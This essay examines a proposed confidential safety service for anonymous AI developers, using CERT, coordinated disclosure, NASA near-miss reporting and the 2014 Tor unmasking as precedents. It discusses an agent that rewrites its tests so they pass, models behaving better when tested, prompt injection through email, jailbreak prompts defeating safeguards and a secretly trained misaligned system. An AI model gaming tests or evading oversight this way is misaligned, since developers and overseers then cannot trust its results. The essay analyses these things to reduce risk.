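# Confidential Safety Assistance for Anonymous and Undisclosed AI Developers

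## What a confidential safety service would do, and the emergency teams it copies

A proposed confidential safety service would advise AI developers on making their systems less likely to cause harm, and would keep secret who had asked. It would serve developers outside the few large laboratories that build the most capable models. Some would work openly and want only their requests kept private. Others would be undisclosed developers, whose identity or project is unknown to the public, to regulators or even to the service. No service exactly like this appears to exist. The closest equivalent is the computer emergency response team (CERT), which takes reports of security incidents and flaws, advises those affected and warns others.

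The service could offer clients anonymity, meaning it does not know who they are, or confidentiality, meaning it knows or could find out but promises not to tell.

### What a client might ask for

Safety assistance covers advice, testing and tools meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. Alignment is the part that deals with the aims a system acts on. An aligned system does what its makers or users intend, even in situations their instructions don't cover. But the word has no settled meaning. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that it can mean alignment with a specific user or with the values of society at large. If an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages) carries out a swindler's wishes, it is aligned only with its user.

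More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) that divides safety work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. A small developer would mostly have questions about its own system. A team that sells a customer-service agent might ask how to stop hidden instructions in a stranger's email from hijacking it. A team about to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might want someone to check how easily a stranger could retrain the model for harm, since nobody can recall weights after release. A developer that suspects its model behaves better when it detects a test might just want an outsider to read its test results.

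Only some of this calls for new research. Bengio and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, though they partly blame weak incentives and accountability, which advice does not change. Gekker and colleagues found that developers often lack clear, practical guidance on defences, and they propose a public "Start here" page for builders who are not security experts. Their subject is security, which only partly overlaps with alignment, and some of them disclose that they work for companies that sell security services to AI developers. Still, the gap they describe is plausible. A web page would fill only part of it, and the service would add a person who can examine a particular system and identify what is wrong with it.

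### The worm of 1988 and the first response team

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the Internet. The Internet was then the main computer network of American researchers and had some 60,000 computers. According to the University of St Andrews' *The first Internet worm (1988)*, Morris "meant no harm" and was experimenting with what was possible.

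The audit office of the US Congress investigated the incident (GAO, 1989). The worm got in through flaws in two common programs, one for delivering mail and one for looking up information about users. It also guessed passwords and used lists of trusted machines that could connect without one. It destroyed no files, but it copied itself so often that the computers had little capacity left for anything else. Press accounts said about 6,000 machines were infected, apparently because someone had applied MIT's estimate for its own machines, 10 per cent, to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. There is no official figure, partly because no organisation was responsible for counting.

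Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, posted patches for both flaws within two days, but getting them to the people who needed them was harder. Users did not know whom to tell about the worm. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no on-site expert in UNIX, the affected operating system, received conflicting advice about fixes and struggled to work out which was reliable. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from messages about the fix. Almost a month later, a number of them had reportedly still not reconnected their machines. At a post-mortem meeting on 8 November, participants called for a central place where users could report problems and get solutions.

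DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded the first CERT within about a week of that meeting. It had a staff of five at Carnegie Mellon University in Pennsylvania and a list of more than 100 specialists who had agreed to be on call. According to GAO, its three functions were to coordinate the response to emergencies, act as a clearing point for information about flaws and fixes, and promote precautions. It had no authority over anyone, and its officials recognised that sites would follow its recommendations only if it earned their trust. The team survives as the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, and many countries and companies now have teams of their own. CERT.br (2019), the Brazilian national team, lists services that expand on the original three functions: monitoring for attacks, handling incidents, handling vulnerabilities, keeping watch on the wider situation and passing on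 knowledge.

This history is encouraging for the proposed service because it shows that a very small staff with no legal powers, and with outside experts to call on, could start work within weeks. But the first CERT served researchers at known institutions, many of which were funded by the same few federal agencies, and few of those researchers had much reason to hide from it.

### One flaw from report to advisory

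Much of a CERT's work today is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before the public learns of it. The order matters because people can work out from a patch where the flaw is. In October 1988, shortly before the worm, Berkeley sent out a patch for a hole in FTPD, a program that transfers files, but other suppliers of UNIX had not released one. In November and December intruders used the hole to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose supplier had no patch ready, and at the Mitre Corporation, which had patched many of its machines but not the one the intruders found. GAO called this a race between intruders and the managers applying the fix.

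Suppose a researcher today finds a similar hole in a file-transfer program that one company wrote and two others have built into their products. The hole lets a stranger read private files. The researcher sends CERT/CC a report, and such reports often include a proof of concept, which is working code that shows the flaw can be exploited. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC gives the researcher's name to the vendors and includes it in the public credits unless the researcher asks it not to.

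Analysts then check the report. They may decline it, depending on how serious the flaw is, how many people it affects and whether their help would add anything. They have to be selective because of the workload. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, runs a similar process, and its response team has between 360 and 400 cases open at a time, Cybersecurity Dive reported from the DEF CON security conference in 2026.

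If they take the case, the analysts contact the vendors as soon as is practical. In this case, the vendors are the company that wrote the program and the two that built it into their products, which may not know they have a problem. CERT/CC may also inform trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, including independent experts, its sponsors, vendors whose products do not have the flaw, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes is at risk.

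The embargo then begins, an agreed period during which everyone told about the flaw keeps it secret. CERT/CC's standard limit is 45 days from the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC reasons that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet. Without a deadline, researchers who lost patience would publish on their own to pressure the vendor.

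Meanwhile, the vendors write the fix. This can be slow for good reasons. One large vendor told GAO that a single fix required about 12 patches for different machines and versions, and that each had to be checked for new vulnerabilities. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a set of slides on CISA's procedure, describes the analyst asking the researcher to confirm that the patch works, with a laboratory available if the researcher or the vendor stops responding. The schedule also leaves time for users to install the patch.

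The process ends with a public advisory. The researcher and the vendor both review CISA's draft. The flaw receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the industry-wide catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and CISA publishes the advisory. CERT/CC also publishes the vendor's own statement, even when the vendor disputes the finding.

This process can keep the reporter's identity confidential for as long as the reporter likes, but it keeps the flaw confidential for only about six weeks. The company whose product is at fault gets no lasting confidentiality, because the process is meant to tell the public which product to repair. A client of the proposed service would usually be in that company's position, asking about a fault in its own system, and would want lasting confidentiality. The better precedent for such a client is the other half of a CERT's work, in which a site under attack calls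 to ask what to do.

### Where an AI failure differs from a software flaw

The advisory also needs something to recommend, normally a patch, and AI failures often have no such simple fix. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) starts from the fact that users expect a machine-learning system to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one message is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed messages may call only for fresh training data. A simple recipe that gets any message past the filter is worth reporting. Cases in between require a judgement about failure rates and what the system was for, whereas an analyst can usually confirm a software vulnerability by running a proof of concept.

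Remedies are also less certain to work. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its purpose. Cattell and colleagues add that many models run on the vendor's own servers, where outsiders cannot see which version they are using, so nobody outside can reproduce the original fault after a repair. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says of agents that "there's no patch to issue" when a model finds and uses access it should not have had. Krell thinks the most useful reports would concern near misses, which rarely become public. An example is an agent that probes a boundary and fails to get through.

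Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, even a successful repair is hard to recognise. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2 per cent of its runs, and its developer changes something, runs it 50 times and sees no trouble. If the change did nothing, the chance of 50 clean runs is still $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. The developer needs 149 clean runs to bring the chance of being fooled below 5 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues list among the field's urgent problems the need for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

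It may also be unclear who the vendor is, because many small developers build on a model that another company trained. Some flaws can affect many models at once, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these universal. A client's private question might therefore reveal a flaw that dozens of other developers need to know about. CERT/CC resolves this conflict between confidentiality and warning others by publishing. A service that has promised confidentiality would have to find a way to pass on the flaw without identifying the client.

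The precedent is still useful. CERT/CC already takes in reports of AI flaws, and Lauren McIlvenny of its parent institute expects it to issue CVE numbers and public notes for them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Longpre and colleagues judge flaw reporting for AI to be "decades behind" its software counterpart, which they treat as the standard to reach. Of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, only 3 let the reporter stay anonymous, and CERT/CC's is one of them. Software reporting was also never as orderly as the steps above suggest, as Mitre's one unpatched computer showed. A CERT's known address, its staff who can tell a serious report from a trivial one, and its list of experts to call seem to carry over well, but the patch and the public notice carry over only in part.

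### The case in six premises

The argument for the service rests on six claims.

1. Developers outside the major laboratories can cause serious harm and lack safety expertise. Morris was one student with no bad intentions. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best models with public weights, which anyone can download and modify, trail the most advanced models by 3 to 12 months. The claim about expertise needs its own evidence, because a team may know what to do and not bother, and advice does little for a team like that.

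2. Some of these developers would ask for help only in confidence. If they would ask openly, a public helpdesk could do the same work without the cost and suspicion that secrecy brings.

3. The service can keep its promise of secrecy. The threats include courts, hackers and its own staff, and also the question itself, since a detailed account of an unusual system may be enough to identify its maker.

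4. Help can lower risk without a large capability gain, that is, without much increasing what the client's system can do. The difficulty is that an unreliable system is often both dangerous and not very useful, and one repair may cure both.

5. The service can avoid aiding people who mean harm. Much safety advice is dual-use, which is to say useful for protection and for harm alike.

6. Offering help does not encourage reckless projects. Economists call the danger moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk because help or protection is available. A founder who would have shelved a risky product might go ahead because there is now someone to ring.

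Without the first three, the service would attract no clients worth helping, or would betray the ones it had. The other three determine whether it does more good than harm, and they do not have to hold in every case. A service that occasionally helped a criminal could still be worth running if it prevented enough accidents elsewhere. How many it would need to prevent depends on how much harm the worst client could do.

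The premises are also in tension. Anonymity is the surest protection for a client, because nobody can obtain a name from the service if it never had one, but it also removes most of the information the service could use to recognise a client with bad aims.

### Three enquirers with one message

Suppose the service receives this message: "Our agent is supposed to repair code until all the tests pass. It has started changing the tests. How do we make it stop?" This problem arises naturally with programming agents because the developer wants working code but checks for it with tests. Editing a test so that it always passes can be less work than fixing the code, and the test results look the same either way.

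A competent adviser could recommend keeping the tests where the agent can run them but not alter them, holding back a second set that the agent never sees and comparing the two results, and logging every file the agent changes. If the developer also trains the model, the adviser could recommend checking whether training has rewarded the agent for passing tests by cheating. Locking the tests away removes that opportunity but may leave the tendency to cheat, which could then reappear somewhere harder to deal with.

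Three invented enquirers send the message, word for word the same.

One is an honest start-up of twelve people. It sells an agent, built on a downloaded model, that maintains bookkeeping software for small firms. Nobody on the staff has worked on AI safety. The founders have not told customers or investors that the agent cheats, and they fear that a rumour about it would put the company out of business. They would give the service their name if they believed the service would keep it confidential.

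Another is a state-backed project whose engineers may not say which government pays them or what the agent is for. The agent could be maintaining software for a tax office or a weapons system. An agent that falsifies its own checks while maintaining a weapons system is alarming no matter who owns it. Outsiders have a strong interest in seeing it fixed, but they may have an equally strong interest in the project failing. The service might also be breaking the law by answering.

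The last is a fraud group whose agent builds websites for fake shops. The agent has been rewriting the tests that check whether the payment pages work, so some of the pages are broken and the group loses money. The group wants a more reliable tool, but the fault has been protecting the public in a small way, and the adviser's reply would remove that protection.

The service cannot tell the three senders apart from the wording of the message. If it asked for more detail before answering, the start-up could provide it within the hour, the engineers on the state project would probably have to refuse, and the fraud group could claim to maintain bookkeeping software for small firms.

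## Which developers it would serve and whether they would ask

The example assumes that the start-up, the state project and the fraud group would write to the service, but real developers may never do so. The first two premises hold only if some developers outside the major laboratories need the help and would ask a stranger for it.

Undisclosed developers differ in what they hide and from whom. Sometimes nobody outside the team knows it exists. Sometimes an intermediary, such as the service, knows the team's name but the public doesn't. A well-known company may keep only the project secret. The developer may also be a government, which can make it a crime to talk about the work.

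### Developers unknown to everyone

Although undisclosed developers can't be identified, it is possible to check how much one could do with an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, the best of these models have trailed the best closed models, which people can use only through their makers, by about four months since January 2026. On the index used for this estimate, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking, at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026.

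The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as a closed model that Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. Each run cost about $46 at advertised prices. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. AISI also notes that the maker of an open-weight model cannot monitor or ban people who run copies on private systems.

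A later model in the same family shows the harm more concretely. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, already published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000, which a single person can afford. GAO described this race between patching and intrusion in 1989.

So an unknown team could do serious damage. But most of this evidence concerns deliberate attackers, who would not ask for safety help. The case for the service depends more on accidents, such as a badly supervised agent using the same skills in ways its owner never intended. The tests measure those skills but provide little evidence of how often small teams lose control of their agents.

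Training a new model at the frontier takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but some training can now be spread across many sites. In May 2025 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, released INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion parameters that it had trained on computers contributed from around the world. The company did this in public, started from another firm's open-weight model, and used far less computing power than the leading laboratories do. The project is not evidence that anyone is secretly training a dangerous model this way. For now, an unknown developer would more likely modify a downloaded model.

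### Developers known only to an intermediary

There are recent examples of this kind of non-disclosure. OpenRouter is a platform that gives programmers access to many companies' models. On 20 August 2026, it added a model whose maker had chosen to stay anonymous during a preview, according to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* listing. OpenRouter forwarded every request to the maker, so it presumably knew the maker's identity, but the public didn't. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the head of the payments company Stripe called the model "very impressive", and that a coding tool offering it said the provider had capacity for 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Some users guessed that the maker was Z.ai, and others guessed Microsoft. Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that the model was its own, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as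 Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026).

Other companies had done the same that year. A model called Hunter Alpha appeared on 11 March, and many people thought the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had made it. A week later it turned out to belong to the phone and car maker Xiaomi, as The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), lists further cases from Z.ai, Ant Group and Alibaba, and notes that OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA have used the same arrangement.

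These episodes bear on premise 2 because they show companies accepting outside testing while an intermediary withholds their names. A user who found a dangerous flaw in Ox Alpha that week would have had to go through OpenRouter to tell its maker. But the companies were large and hid for days rather than years, and GeekPark's explanation is that the mystery was good marketing. A founder who fears ruin if anyone hears about a fault is in a different position. The maker of one anonymous offering, Union Alpha, has not been revealed, and a website that promotes it still labels it "identity undisclosed". Union Alpha runs several language models in parallel and merges their answers, so it is weak evidence that an unknown team can train a frontier model.

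Companies like these also probably have safety expertise already. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Z.ai had not published a safety framework for the model, which would state which dangers the company tests for and what it would do if it found them.

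Ignorance could explain this, but so could different priorities. The same article quotes a Stanford researcher who says China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A company able to train GLM-5.2 could surely train it to refuse some requests, though AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often undo such training easily. The major laboratories' safeguards can also fail. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeat those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

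The evidence for Premise 1 is therefore incomplete. There is good evidence that some developers outside the leading American laboratories are powerful, and some evidence, from Gekker and colleagues, that many small builders lack practical guidance. It is much less clear how many developers are both powerful and lacking guidance. The most likely candidates are small teams that run a strong downloaded model as an agent, because they can get a powerful system this way without gaining experience.

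### Secret projects inside known companies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the most dangerous undisclosed project may belong to a well-known company. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and sees a good chance that someone will train one before 2030. He guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects their leaders to wait longer with AGI because they would fear a public backlash, stronger competition, and a government that might slow or stop the project. He also expects AGI to be easier to keep secret than earlier corporate projects, because AI would be doing much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

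Kokotajlo thinks the danger comes from how few people would be left to check the system. A few dozen employees would have to judge whether to trust it. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of the employees' warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outsiders for fear of leaks. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe to be aligned.

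Several steps in Kokotajlo's argument are weak, and he concedes some of them. The figure of three to nine months is a guess. Companies also have a strong reason to release a product that would earn them a fortune, and it is hard to release a product while keeping it secret. Kokotajlo grants in a footnote that concealment might fail if training required learning from millions of conversations with customers. He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did. If so, fear of rivals is a poor reason for secrecy, although developers could still fear a backlash or a shutdown. A critical comment below the essay challenges the proposed remedy, but not the forecast of secrecy. The commenter doubts that publicity would spread power, since either the developers or the president would still decide what goals to give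 the system.

If Kokotajlo is right, the project would have plenty of safety staff by ordinary standards but would lack independent critics. A confidential service could supply a few, but he proposes instead that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the models they use internally, and publish their reasons for thinking the systems safe so that anyone can challenge them. A confidential adviser would be a poor substitute for that, and might do harm if executives cited the adviser as a reason not to publish. The more plausible client is a single worried engineer on the project who asks without the company's knowledge.

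### State programmes

Some governments build AI openly. In September 2025 Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, along with details of its training. Military work is less visible. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The resulting systems may not be made public, even though the contracts are. There is no public evidence that any government is secretly training its own frontier model, but a well-run secret programme would leave little.

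Contracts like these suggest that secret state work may often be done through companies that already employ safety researchers. A state also has security agencies and can recruit experts who hold clearances. If a programme lacks good advice, its engineers may still face prison for describing their work to an outsider, whatever the service promises. So although the stakes in this group may be very high, it is the least likely of the four to ask for help.

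### Existing places to ask

Several existing or proposed channels offer confidential help to people with questions about AI. Third Opinion is the closest to the service discussed here. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, runs it for people at the frontier of the field who have seen something worrying but are unsure whether their concern is warranted.

In AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and no clues to the employee's or employer's identity, then submits it through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The system stores no email address, so the employee has to log in every day or two to check for a reply. AIWI's staff help refine the question, sometimes in an anonymous call, and agree with the employee on which independent experts to approach. The experts accept confidentiality terms before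 they see the question. The staff relay the answers and any follow-up questions, and delete the conversation after 21 days without activity.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, whose laboratory doesn't publish the results of its model tests. He first asks whether it should. After a call, he instead asks which considerations should decide this and what other laboratories have done. Several researchers answer him over about three weeks.

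Tom wants to know whether something is wrong, whereas a developer usually knows that something is and wants to fix it. That tends to require showing somebody the logs, code or test results, which Third Opinion forbids. It also asks whether the employee is concerned that the organisation may be acting against the public interest, and a founder seeking help is unlikely to describe the problem that way. An engineer could still get a general technical answer, since AIWI's list of topics includes shutdown mechanisms and safe retraining. But the service is meant for work on frontier models, so the bookkeeping start-up would probably not qualify.

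Zachary Stein-Perlman, who tracks the laboratories' conduct on a site called AI Lab Watch, has offered a less formal service. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, he invited current and prospective staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Meta AI to confidential calls about what the laboratories were doing on safety and what they had promised. He also offered to connect potential whistleblowers with former laboratory employees, employment lawyers and people who know how to deal with the press. He called the service experimental and committed to it for at least a month. A reader asked what evidence there was that he could keep a secret, a question any new service would face from the start. He replied that he had none a stranger could easily check, and someone who knew him vouched for him.

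In 2024, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed an AI safety hotline in *MIT Technology Review*, which laboratory staff could call for an informal expert opinion before deciding whether to raise an alarm. The hotline does not seem to have been set up.

Third Opinion, the consultations and the hotline are all meant for worried individuals. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would serve outside researchers who find flaws in other people's systems. A researcher would fill in a standard report covering the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and, where it matters, how often it occurs. The centre would then pass the report to everyone affected, including the makers of other models with the same flaw.

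Longpre and Appel say that many researchers now report nothing, or tell only one of the companies concerned. Their plan would solve this problem by having a centre send developers reports about themselves, but the centre could reach only developers it knows of. The proposed SAFE initiative would likewise share information about dangerous agents among companies.

None of these channels is for a developer that wants help with its own system. That could mean there is an unmet need, or that few developers have ever asked for such help. Usage figures would help determine which, but none appear to be public for Third Opinion or the consultations. AIWI was still offering Third Opinion in July 2026, which suggests only that it still expected some people to use it.

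### How response teams and pilots came to report

CERT/CC's early years show how quickly people may take up a new place to ask. It promised not to name the sites that contacted it, and its own statistics record the following number of incidents reported each year:

| 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 132 | 252 | 406 | 773 | 1,334 | 2,340 | 2,412 | 2,573 | 2,134 | 3,734 |

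The 1988 figure covers only the last weeks of the year. CERT/CC didn't receive more than a thousand reports in a year until 1993, so hearing from only 20 developers in its first year would not mean that a safety service had failed. But reports grew more slowly than the Internet, which had about 130,000 computers in mid-1989 and about 37 million in mid-1998. Over that period, computers rose about 280-fold and annual reports 28-fold, so reports per computer fell by nine-tenths. The comparison is rough because an incident could involve one site or thousands, but the figures don't suggest that trust in CERT/CC made reporting a universal habit.

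The sites that did call had an obvious reason to ask for help, since they were victims of intruders who were breaking into their computers. A developer whose own agent misbehaves is more like a pilot who has made a mistake, and the aviation industry found a way to get pilots to talk about their mistakes.

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but that airline warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and in 1976 the FAA handed the task to NASA,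 which has no power over them.

Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, the pilot sends NASA an account with a name and telephone number. An analyst may call to clarify details. NASA then removes everything that identifies the pilot and returns the slip with the name on it, which the pilot keeps as proof of having reported. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it may still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection applies only if the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no other violation in the past five years. It does not cover crimes or accidents. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

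Reports are confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA knows the reporter's name for as long as it needs to ask questions. Separation from the regulator matters as much as secrecy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries and finds that few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them. The prospect of a fine would deter people from reporting voluntarily to the agency that imposes it. The paper also finds that the FAA now runs at least eight voluntary programmes, with separate ones for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

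Reporting can be nearly complete when nobody has anything to hide. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Because a bird strike is seldom the pilot's fault, it is less embarrassing to report than an agent that falsifies its tests. The reporting rate among AI developers would therefore probably be no higher than 91 per cent.

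### What an AI developer would gain by asking

A safety service could be as neutral as NASA, but it could not offer the same immunity, because only an authority with the power to punish can promise not to. Immunity gives pilots a reason to report because it protects their licences. The founder of an AI start-up has no licence to lose, and in most places no regulator would have penalised the fault anyway, so the founder currently gets no protection in return for reporting it. If the new legal duties to report AI incidents come with penalties, governments may eventually be able to waive those penalties for developers who come forward.

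Employees who ask on their own account may lack legal protection. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) explains that the law often protects whistleblowers only when they report a violation, and much of what is dangerous in AI development is legal. Only a few American states protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Frontier laboratories also pay their staff largely in shares, which the statutes don't explicitly protect, so an engineer could lose a good part of several years' pay.

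A simple calculation shows what this does to premise 2. Suppose a founder values the service's help at $B$, puts the chance that the request becomes public at $q$, and expects to lose $D$ if it does. Leaving aside the time it takes, asking is worthwhile when

$$B > qD.$$

If fixing the agent that edits its tests is worth $50,000 to the start-up, and a rumour about it would cost $5 million, the founder should ask only if $q$ is below 1 per cent. A pilot who files a report also avoids a penalty worth $W$, so the condition becomes $B + W > qD$. For an AI developer, $W$ is close to zero.

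This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders unless the founder cares about it or expects to suffer consequences from it. A service that relied on self-interest would therefore hear mostly about faults that cost its clients money, such as an agent that falsifies tests or deletes files, and less about a model that works well for its owner but would also help a stranger attack a hospital. Some founders do care, and people who went into AI worried about its dangers may care a lot. We don't know how many of them work outside the major laboratories, and we would learn more from a year's trial with a published count of enquiries than from further analogies.

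$B$ may also be falling. It includes only what the service adds to what the founder could find out alone, and anyone can now question an open-weight model on their own computer without sending data to its maker. For a common fault, that private answer is probably good enough. The service would have to do better on uncommon faults, which also require the client to reveal the most. A new service can do little about $D$, but it has some control over $q$, and it would have to convince a founder who has never met its staff that $q$ is low.

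## Keeping a client's identity secret

A founder estimating $q$, the chance that a request becomes public, could start with a case from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Defense Department. The SEI is home to CERT/CC, the first response team. In 2014 SEI researchers unmasked users of an anonymity network, and police later obtained some of the results.

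### The attack on Tor

Tor, the network Third Opinion uses for its questions, sends each connection through a chain of relays, usually three. The first relay, called the entry guard, can see the user's internet address, the last can see the destination, and no relay can see both. Bentham's Gaze's *How Tor’s privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises* (2015) calls this design "distributed trust", because an attacker who breaks into a single computer should learn nothing useful. Tor also carries hidden services, which are websites that conceal their own location. Before visiting one, the user's software looks it up in a directory spread across many relays.

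About 115 new relays joined the Tor network on 30 January 2014. The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, noticed them but decided they were too small a share of the network to matter. *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014) explains how the attackers running them linked users to hidden services. When a user looked up a hidden service on one of these relays, the relay sent the service's name back along the chain of relays, coded as a pattern of two kinds of control message. If the user's entry guard, the first relay in the chain, was also one of the 115, it read the pattern and matched the service to the user's address. The attackers could not see which pages the user opened, or whether the user visited the site at all.

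The relays had about 6.4 per cent of the network's entry-guard capacity. Tor's software used three guards at a time in that period. If it picked them at random, weighted by capacity, a user's chance of having at least one hostile guard was $1 - 0.936^3 \approx 0.18$. The risk grew as users changed guards over the following months, although the attackers also needed to control the directory relay for the site in question.

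Meanwhile, researchers at CERT, the institute's security division, submitted a talk about unmasking Tor users to Black Hat, a security conference. According to the timeline in Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014), the Tor Project heard of the research that spring and asked for details, but the researchers gave it only a few hints. These helped it find the relays, which it removed on 4 July. On 21 July Black Hat withdrew the talk because the university had not approved the material for release. The Tor Project said in *On the recent Black Hat 2014 Talk Cancellation* (2014) that it had not asked for the cancellation.

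### What the court record shows

The link to the police came out in the prosecution of Brian Farrell, whom the government accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, a drugs market that operated as a hidden service. Judge Richard Jones set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (23 February 2016). SEI identified Farrell's internet address while running computers on the Tor network during research funded by the Defense Department. Police then obtained the address by subpoenaing the university. Motherboard reported that, according to the search warrant against Farrell, investigators had about 78 addresses from which people had opened the market's vendor section.

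The claim that the FBI paid for the attack has much weaker support. In November 2015 the Tor Project wrote in *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* that it had been told of a payment of at least $1 million. Its sources were unnamed people in the security community, according to Help Net Security's *Tor Project claims FBI paid university researchers $1m to unmask Tor users* (2015). The FBI called the allegation inaccurate. Carnegie Mellon said in its *Media Statement* (2015) that it complies with lawful subpoenas and "receives no funding for its compliance". That denies payment for handing over data but doesn't address who paid for the research. According to Judge Jones's order, the Defense Department funded it. The order mentions no payment by the FBI. It does mention meetings attended by both SEI and the Justice Department, but not what was discussed.

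In *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?*, published on 16 November 2015, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that CERT/CC had "lost its credibility as an honest broker". He also accused both the researchers and CERT of not telling the Tor Project about the flaw. He withdrew the accusation against CERT a month later: "I was wrong. CERT did disclose to Tor." His correction fits the Tor Project's remark in July 2014 that it was working with CERT on a coordinated disclosure, though the attack had run for five months by then.

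The people SEI unmasked had never asked CERT/CC for help, and there is no evidence that CERT/CC revealed the name of a site that had, so this is not a case of a response team breaking its promise to a client. But it shows that police can obtain what a respected institution has collected, and that an institution may do other work that conflicts with its promise. CERT/CC kept coordinating disclosures after the affair and now takes reports of AI flaws.

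### Courts, funders and staff

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give evidence. American prosecutors can usually issue one without showing probable cause, which a search warrant requires. The recipient can ask a court to cancel it, but Carnegie Mellon has not said whether it tried.

A client might not be able to object either. Judge Jones held that Tor users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their internet addresses, because they give those addresses to strangers who run relays. The Tor Project (2016) replied that he had misunderstood the network. An entry guard receives a user's address but not the destination, and the attackers had to interfere at a second point to connect the two. This seems to describe Tor correctly, but one federal judge has already rejected its legal significance.

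Civil lawsuits, as well as prosecutors, could expose a client. If the start-up's agent ruined a customer's accounts, the customer could sue and demand every document about the fault, including any advice the company had sought. Even if the service protected its own files perfectly, the lawsuit would still reveal the company's request for help, because the founder kept a copy of the email.

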